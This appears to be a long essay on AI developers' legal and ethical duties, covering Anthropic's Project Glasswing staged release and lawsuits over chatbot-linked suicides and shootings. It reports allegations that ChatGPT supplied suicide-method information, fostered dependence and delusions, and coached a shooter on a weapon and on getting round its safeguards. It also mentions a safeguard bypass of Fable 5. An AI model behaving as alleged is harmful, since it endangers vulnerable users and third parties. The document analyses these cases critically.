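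Lange mainly discusses assistants that flatter people to keep them talking or that gradually encourage delusions, and does not discuss catastrophes. But the proposal offers a useful way to deal with conflicts of interest. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client can't rely on her judgment. She must eliminate the conflict if possible. If not, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgment, and if she can't do that either, she must stop.

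A developer with a bunker could remove the conflict of interest by giving no places to people who vote on releases. Or it could try to counteract the conflict by having outsiders review the decision, with access to the firm's data and the authority to publish what they find. If neither worked, it would have to hold back the release. The first option is the simplest, and scientists with places could still advise the people who vote.

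The duty of candour could also require a developer to warn its users, since a fiduciary must disclose facts that people need to protect themselves. Lange limits this duty to matters within the relationship, so it may not cover a war over AGI. If it did, a warning to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would soon reach almost everyone else.

However, loyalty to users is a poor basis for duties to bystanders. Under Lange's definition, a loyal developer may not put the interests of third parties, including bystanders, above those of its users. Suppose releasing a model would save each user an hour a week but put people who never use it in serious danger. If loyalty to users were the developer's only duty, it would have to release the model.

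Lange takes no position on what developers owe to society, and the proposed duties are not absolute. Other fiduciaries also have duties that limit their loyalty. A lawyer must be loyal to her client but may not help him plan a murder. Safety law and the ordinary duty not to injure people should similarly limit a developer's loyalty to its users.

The alternative is to extend loyalty to everyone, as OpenAI did in its Charter. A trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially unless the terms of the trust favour some, so if humanity is the beneficiary, OpenAI's scientists have the same claim as anyone else. Places in the bunker would have to go to whoever was in most danger or could do the most good there, whether or not they worked for OpenAI.

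## Project Glasswing, where selected organisations were protected first

By April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Criminals could have used it to break into other people's systems, so Anthropic kept it from the public. On 7 April it announced that it was giving the model to chosen organisations so that they could repair their software before such abilities spread. These repairs can also protect people outside those organisations, since a repaired web browser protects everyone who installs the repair.

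A staged release gives a product to selected recipients before, or instead of, general release. Firms usually do this to find faults in the product, but Anthropic did it in Project Glasswing to find faults in products made by others.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and change and volunteers often maintain. The model had already found thousands of serious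 flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic gave a more precise selection rule on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and health care organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access to the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

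Access changed several more times that year. The later dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) and *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic starts admitting about 150 more |
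| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a few partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, without instructing it directly |
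| 6 October | Security teams and individuals can apply for Mythos 5.1 |

By December, independent researchers could apply to use Mythos for defensive work by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aimed to reply within two days. Only organisations could apply for the two higher tiers, which allow testing systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, down from $25 for the preview.

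### Repairing software that everyone uses

Anthropic had built a model that could find flaws in other people's software, and it intended to release similar models to the public eventually. Because it had not created the flaws, it was partly a rescuer, helping people defend against models that rivals would soon build. It was also partly a developer making its own future product less dangerous.

Project Glasswing's case for starting with a few large organisations is that fixing their code protects everyone who relies on it. A hospital that runs Windows can't repair it, but it benefits when Microsoft does. Repairing shared software is like choosing the safer design in the earlier example, where the firm's other option was to hand out doses one at a time.

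This reasoning fits some partners better than others. The Linux Foundation supports the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. JPMorgan's code mostly serves JPMorgan, so repairing it does little for other banks' customers. The bank's claim to early protection has to rest on how many people depend on it directly, which is the idea behind the 100 million figure. A bank of similar size in Europe or India would have the same claim.

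Even a repair to shared software helps outsiders only if they install it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and each has a 2% chance of being attacked once criminals can find it. We should expect 200 attacks. If an early repair reaches 8,000 of the organisations, we should expect only 40. But criminals can also learn from a published repair that the flaw exists. If this doubles the risk for the other 2,000 organisations, the expected number of attacks rises to 80. The early repair still prevents 120 attacks, but the organisations that couldn't update are worse off. Hospitals are likely to be among them, because some of their old equipment no longer gets updates.

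Anthropic's early results were much better for finding flaws than for fixing them. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. But Anthropic had also scanned open-source projects itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed only 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but it accepted that the model was adding work to an overloaded system.

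The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that criminals could still use, but that reason doesn't apply to totals, and the company's update does not give the number of partners' flaws that had been fixed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much the partners' early access was protecting them.

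Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he were right, early access would have helped the selected organisations less, and being left out would have done less harm to everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, which suggests a real advance. Still, Anthropic agreed that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It had begun selling a scanning tool that used such a model, and customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. The organisations left out of Glasswing therefore had some way to protect themselves.

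Most of the support was $100 million in credits for using the model, but the shortage was of people to check and repair what it found. Only the $4 million in donations could pay maintainers' wages. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic launched in August was also in credits. Credits do help, because the model can draft repairs, but a person still has to review those drafts.

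How much Project Glasswing achieved depends partly on how long the head start lasted. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. By November Anthropic's own comparison listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a cybersecurity test and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%, although each company used different tasks. The defenders seem to have had only months, so every delay in repairing a flaw used up a good part of their advantage.

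### Small banks and hospitals

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that smaller American banks lacked the money and processing power to use the model. Larger banks were passing on what they found so that the smaller ones could prepare. These warnings can help a small bank deal with flaws in widely used programs, but not with mistakes in code it wrote itself.

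The first list of named partners included no hospitals. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, an executive at a Florida hospital group, said he wanted health systems to be involved as soon as possible. He said that their thin margins made advanced security tools hard to afford and that they relied heavily on other companies' software. This reliance partly supports the order in which Anthropic gave access, since giving the model to those software companies could protect many hospitals at once. But it would also make sense to include the makers of medical-records software early. Health care organisations did not join in large numbers until June.

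At first, confidentiality agreements limited what partners could tell others. Anthropic said the partners had asked for these terms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked the company to reconsider them. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Anthropic later loosened the terms so that participants could share important findings outside the programme. Confidentiality is sensible until a flaw is repaired, but a partner that keeps a useful lesson to itself after that weakens the main reason for protecting it first.

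The better reason for a short list of recipients is that each new one might misuse the model or let a criminal get at it. Scarcity is a weaker reason because, unlike with a vaccine, one organisation's use leaves no less for another unless computing power runs short. If the chance of misuse or criminal access is 1 in 10,000 for each organisation, at least one such failure is about 0.5% likely with 50 organisations, 2% likely with 200, and almost certain with 100,000. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so checking applicants more carefully would not be enough on its own.

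The change in August dealt with this problem more directly. It let a customer receive a suggested repair for its own code without being able to ask the model for anything else. Security firms could also build Mythos into their products on the same principle, so a small hospital could get much of the protection without qualifying for the model itself.

### The US government's part

US officials influenced the order of access from the start. In April they encouraged Wall Street banks to test their systems with the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a lack of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*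 (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. Anthropic consulted the government before the larger expansion in June.

The ban of 12 June came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If that finding is right, the ban did little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but it took both new models away from defenders for at least two weeks.

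The government relented on 26 June, but for US institutions first. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary's letter allowed more than 100 of them to use Mythos 5, and that officials in allied countries were frustrated at depending on Washington. Europe had already had to wait in April, when several large American banks had the model and European banks did not. The head of Germany's central bank then called for all institutions to have access, partly to keep competition fair (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In June ENISA lost its access, though *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco, kept the preview.

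A government may owe its own citizens protection first, much as a firm has special obligations to its staff. It may also have evidence about particular recipients, and Semafor reports that the US was worried about a partner with close links to China. That worry is a reason to examine the partner, but it doesn't justify cutting off an allied cybersecurity agency. Countries that use the same software share its flaws, and European defenders can find ones that Americans have missed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting allies weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a shared crisis.

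The government kept a role after the ban ended. Anthropic promised it early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Since October, Anthropic and US officials have also jointly reviewed applications for the highest tier. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Voters can hold a government to account more easily than they can a company, but they can't hold it to account for rules they aren't allowed to read.

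### What the partners and Anthropic gained

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them compete as well as repair their own code. A CrowdStrike executive told Reuters that his team had spent a weekend working out how to use the model before it started looking for flaws. Rivals without the model couldn't begin to learn this. In August, Anthropic said it would work with security companies to put Mythos into the products they sold, which brought protection to more people and gave those companies something new to sell.

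Anthropic had its own interests in the project. It got publicity and charged for use beyond the free credits. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in the company or agreed to invest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the preview, and that OpenAI was choosing recipients for a less restricted model of its own.

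None of this shows that Anthropic chose its partners as favours. Microsoft would be on any sensible list, and Google competes with Anthropic as well as investing in it. The choice of the two security vendors is harder to explain, because there was no obvious reason besides size to prefer them to their rivals. Anthropic could have let other vendors apply on the same published terms, or limited early use of the model to repairing existing software. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. Such a body would have been most useful before Anthropic chose the first partners, since early access was much less of an advantage by October, when anyone in security could apply.

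### Processor flaws and fallout forecasts

Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Google researchers began telling the processor makers about them in June 2017. The makers told large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, and all of them kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes. They planned to tell the public on 9 January 2018, but the news came out on the 3rd. Smaller cloud providers such as Joyent then had to start protecting their customers at once, while larger competitors had already been preparing for months. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had not alerted the government's computer emergency team because it knew of no attacks using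 the flaws.

The processor makers had good reason to tell Microsoft first, because only Microsoft could change Windows. They also had reason to tell cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same machine, but this applied to Joyent as much as to Amazon. They could argue that each extra company made a leak more likely and that Amazon had far more customers to protect, which might justify a short lead but hardly one of several months. Anthropic did better in one respect. It announced the general danger on the first day and kept back only the model and the details of unfixed flaws, so companies outside Glasswing could at least prepare to install fixes faster.

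The US Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of film makers in the 1950s is much harder to defend. Radioactive dust from nuclear tests can spoil photographic film. In January 1951, snow carrying fallout from tests in Nevada fell about 2,000 miles away on Rochester, New York, where Eastman Kodak made film. According to a 1997 article by Pat Ortmeyer and Arjun Makhijani in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kodak complained and threatened to sue, and the commission agreed to tell film makers in advance about tests and where it expected the fallout to land, so that they could protect their materials.

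The commission gave milk drinkers no such warning. Cows ate grass contaminated with radioactive iodine, which passed into their milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer.

Families could have protected themselves cheaply. This form of iodine loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so less than 1% is left after eight weeks. Parents could have given their children powdered milk made before a test, and dairies could have turned the fresh milk into cheese. It is less clear how early the commission understood the danger from milk, but it knew that fallout was reaching distant towns because it was forecasting this for Kodak.

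### Telling a head start from a favour

A head start serves the public if the people who get it can use it to protect others who can't protect themselves. A vaccine maker might treat its irreplaceable specialists first for the same reason. Microsoft could protect others by repairing Windows. Kodak could do nothing about fallout in milk, and it got its fallout forecasts because it had noticed the damage to its film and could afford to sue.

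It also matters whether telling everyone would have created a new danger. Details of an unrepaired flaw can help a criminal, but nobody could have used a fallout forecast to make the milk worse. The commission had already shared its forecasts with an entire industry, which weakens any claim that the timing of its tests was secret. When outsiders can act on a warning and it puts nobody at risk, there is no public-interest reason to make them wait for it.

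If there is a reason to protect some people first, it should also determine how long the others wait and what they eventually get. Software makers can keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, but then they owe their users the repair and a clear prompt to install it. By convention they publish the details about 45 days after the repair, or 90 days after the discovery if there is still no repair. A deadline like this stops a temporary advantage from becoming permanent, although it can expose people who haven't updated in time. Anthropic set no comparable date for widening access to Mythos, and the ban in June shows how quickly a government could have made such a promise impossible to keep.

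Another test is whether a recipient would still have been chosen if it had been a rival of the firm that chose it, or based in another country. Linux's maintainers would pass, since people everywhere run their software. The American institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while ENISA was still waiting, are much less likely to pass.

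## ChatGPT lawsuits by users and by strangers a user attacked

Anthropic could check each organisation before giving it Mythos, but almost anyone can open a ChatGPT account, including a lonely child or a person planning a murder. Families have sued OpenAI for failing to protect users from the chatbot, and strangers attacked by a user have sued it for failing to protect them from that user. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that NPR had counted more than 30 American lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Another 30 people sued OpenAI on 2 September 2026.

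### Two teenagers and their chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which she said had helped build the technology. She claimed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app was defectively designed and that the company was negligent and had failed to warn of the app's dangers. She objected that the bots passed for real people and held sexualised conversations with a child, and that the app lacked proper age checks.

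Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the bots' output as speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She allowed the product claims about the app's design, such as its missing age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, which is enough for a duty of care in Florida.

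On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore decided only that Garcia could pursue her case. No court ever found that the chatbot had caused her son's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, his parents claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in, and that the company had relaxed its rules for such conversations during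 the last year of his life. If that is right, OpenAI can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing he was in danger, although the flags alone don't show that anyone at the company read them.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the boy's death. It said he had misused ChatGPT by violating its terms, which barred anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards or asking it for help to harm themselves. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since ChatGPT could have directed him to help that often and still, on other occasions, produced the replies his parents describe.

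After the Raines sued, Kristie Carrier's lawyers made nearly the same claims over the death of Alice Carrier in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and came to believe, over three months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT, that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works blame ChatGPT for psychotic episodes from which they are recovering. A San Francisco court is handling many of the California cases together.

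### Users who are young, ill or dependent

A reasonable firm considers the people it can expect to use its product. A toymaker must assume that toddlers will put its toys in their mouths, and a developer that knows teenagers use its chatbot can't design it only for healthy adults.

How far a developer must go to rescue a user is less certain. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to get him to a psychiatrist, because they were not professional therapists and had no control over him. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot resembles a pastor more than a hospital, which is a decent answer to the complaint that nobody sent help. But Nally's parents could show at most that the pastors had done too little, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made their son's situation worse. A firm can owe people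 a duty of care over what its own product does to them even if it has no special relationship with them.

A developer has some fairly simple ways to protect children. It can estimate a user's age, tell parents about signs of danger and limit what the chatbot will discuss. Habib's case shows why age may matter more than the words in a conversation. A developer could hardly block every discussion of suffering, and an adult philosophy student might find the same exchange useful. His father, Charbel, asks what purpose a chatbot serves by engaging with children at all. It can help with homework, but that doesn't require an open-ended companion. Character Technologies itself stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots in November 2025.

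A developer usually can't see an ill user's diagnosis, but it can often see delusions and suicidal plans because people type them out. It can test beforehand how its model responds to such messages. It can't ensure that every response is right, and negligence law doesn't compensate people who are harmed even though the developer took reasonable care, as some will be.

Dependence is different because the developer may have helped to create it. An assistant that remembers a user's secrets, agrees with her and always prompts her to continue the conversation is likely to keep her talking. Lange would treat its developer as a fiduciary. Even without that theory, a firm has a strong obligation to reduce a risk that comes from its own design, especially when the main drawback is that people use the product less. A printed warning is a poor substitute because the users who most need it are the least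 able to stop using the product. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind users they knew to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break.

The terms of use reduce these duties less than OpenAI's defence implies. A child can usually cancel a contract. California courts treat misuse as a complete defence only when it was so unusual that the firm could not have foreseen it. A 16-year-old ignoring an age rule is one of the most foreseeable kinds of misuse. OpenAI banned requests for help with self-harm because it expected some people to make them. As with DuPont's precautions, the ban is some evidence that the firm had thought about the danger.

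A user's misuse can still reduce what the firm pays. If a family's losses are $10 million and a jury finds the user 20% responsible, the family gets $8 million. Juries judge a child by what they would expect of a child that age. An adult who works hard to get around the safeguards would probably bear a larger share of the responsibility, though not if the chatbot taught him how. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam it could discuss suicide if the request was for a story.

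### Nine states on false claims of safety

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix describe the suits as separate but coordinated, with long identical passages, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had filed the first such state suit in June, so nine state courts are now due to consider similar claims.

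The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, paranoia and bad tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI released one model after another with too little safety testing, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at a trial.

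A state suing over deception has an easier task than the Raines. Consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties and a court order without proving that the product caused any particular death. A state can also act for the many users whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. But a law against deception may require only honesty, so OpenAI would have a better defence to the states' main charge if it prominently disclosed that ChatGPT could harm children, even if it changed nothing else.

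The states' other main complaint is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. These demands are in tension, because a developer needs some data about its users to estimate their ages. It can meet both by keeping only the data it needs for those estimates.

A duty to advertise honestly does little to protect strangers, who may never have seen the advertising. The states also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents. A person shot by a user has to base a claim on some other duty.

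### A therapist's patient and the woman he threatened

Negligence law does not normally require anyone to control another person or to warn the people that person threatens. The main exception is for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he meant to kill a woman when she came home from abroad. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff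 or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to the patient's intended victim. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should conclude this by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the victim. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The campus police had released Poddar after the psychologist asked them to hold him, but they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar.

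Therapists objected that they couldn't predict violence reliably. The court answered that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that the chance of saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice William Clark dissented because he feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, making it harder to treat the dangerous ones.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the boy had not threatened anyone the county could identify. Since 1985, a statute has limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

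### The account OpenAI banned

Tumbler Ridge is a town of about 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered referring it to the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that about a dozen employees discussed whether to do so and that management decided against it. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a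 credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

| Event | Who says it happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flags the account in June 2025 and considers a referral | OpenAI |
| About a dozen staff discuss it, and some want to tell the police | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Investigators recommend a referral, and the global affairs team overrules them | The plaintiffs; OpenAI denies the team's role |
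| OpenAI bans the account and does not tell the police | OpenAI |
| Van Rootselaar opens a second account | OpenAI, which says it found out only after the shooting |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, not Lehane, and that politics and public relations played no role. But in the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't deny that some investigators wanted to call the police. Even if they did, the company wasn't necessarily negligent, because reasonable people can disagree about a hard case. It would matter a great deal, though, if the people trained to assess threats had agreed with each other and someone worried about publicity had overruled them.

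OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that its staff contacted the RCMP after the killings. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town to apologise that the company had not alerted the police about the banned account. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) quotes him as saying an apology was "necessary to recognize the harm". People often apologise for failing to do things the law did not require, so the letter doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty.

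### Moving the case to Canada

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, alleging that the company had failed to notify the police and had aided and abetted the shooting. The 30 people who sued in September had been at the school and include students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said they sued because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province then sued too, alleging, as the families do, that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

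OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the suits so that British Columbia's courts can hear them. It argues that the police, doctors, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in the province, where a California court can't compel anyone to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues in its filings that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating firms based there (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The suits were still in the California court in early December.

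The point about witnesses is good, because to win, the families must show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the killings, and that depends on what the RCMP would have done with it. The argument about the province's interest is much weaker, because the province has chosen to sue in California. The conduct at issue is also a San Francisco company's decision about what to do with its own records.

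Moving the case could change how much the victims receive. In 1978 Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000. Adjusted for inflation, the cap is now over C$400,000. American juries have no such limit in most cases of this kind. In 1986 an American judge sent the Bhopal claims to India on similar grounds, and most victims received very little.

OpenAI is also resisting disclosure in British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's demand for documents in an investigation of the case. A company can accept a court's authority and still contest an order, but OpenAI's challenge makes it harder to believe that a move to Canada would bring the evidence out sooner.

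In California, OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations under seal. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province opposed the sealing. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law against disclosing people's electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. Her finding leaves open whether the law could apply, so users cannot be sure that it protects what they tell a chatbot as it protects their email.

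The order decides who can read the logs and does not rule on fault. Corley described one of the central issues as how ChatGPT responded to a person who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". On that description, Van Rootselaar was a vulnerable user as well as a danger to others, and more care for her might also have protected the people she killed.

### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

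Strangers who sue OpenAI can argue that it had a special relationship with the attacker, as Poddar's therapists had with him. People confide in ChatGPT, sometimes more frankly than in anyone else, and OpenAI can read what they write. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge danger and can start the process of committing him to a hospital, while OpenAI can do little more than close an account. It would be unreasonable to treat OpenAI as its users' therapist merely because it stores their conversations.

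The comparison with Moore is much closer once trained staff have read a particular user's messages, because the company then has specific knowledge and an easy way to act on it. A duty limited to such cases wouldn't require OpenAI to monitor everyone, but it might tempt firms to review less, just as liability can discourage a firm from looking for other dangers. Courts could reduce that temptation by also asking whether it was reasonable for a firm not to review obvious warnings.

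The requirement of an identifiable victim is a more serious obstacle. The public accounts of the June 2025 messages do not show that Van Rootselaar had named anyone at the school, and under *Thompson* a threat to an undefined group creates no duty to warn. The court reasoned in 1980, in part, that a general warning to the parents in a neighbourhood would do little good. That reason hardly applies when a company can give the police the details of one dangerous person.

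The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI's own product contributed to the danger. Like Corby Kuciemba's claim, this argument does not depend on a special relationship. *Mother Jones* reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar advice on improving a homemade ammunition device and on getting round ChatGPT's own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI did more than fail to warn others. The passages on weapons matter most to this claim, but they will stay out of public view at the plaintiffs' request.

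OpenAI faces similar claims over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT, and a woman who sued says it encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

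OpenAI's defence against the claim that it should have warned someone looks stronger in the Florida case than in the Canadian one, where it had reviewed the account months before anyone died. Florida's courts have also been less receptive to *Tarasoff*, and in 1991 an appeal court there declined to impose the duty on a psychiatrist. But saying that nobody at the company knew does not answer the claim that the chatbot encouraged him, just as a car maker can be liable for faulty brakes without knowing who is driving.

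The allegations of a stalking victim, suing as Jane Doe, are closer to the facts of *Tarasoff*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports what she alleges. OpenAI's systems deactivated her stalker's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, human reviewers restored it after seeing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and messages naming people he was targeting. She says she later reported him herself, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Prosecutors eventually charged him with four felonies.

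Jane Doe's allegations in Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) are unproven. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that covers someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. If her account is right, most of the usual reasons against a duty don't apply, because the victim was identifiable, human reviewers had seen the threats, and she had contacted OpenAI herself, so the company could have warned her by replying.

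### A million false alarms

OpenAI can't simply report everyone whose messages look dangerous. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, 100 of them are planning violence, and a detector catches 99% of the planners but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 99 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about 1 alert in 10,000 would be true. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but planners are so rare that false alerts far outnumber true ones. If 10,000 users were planning violence, about 1 alert in 100 would be true.

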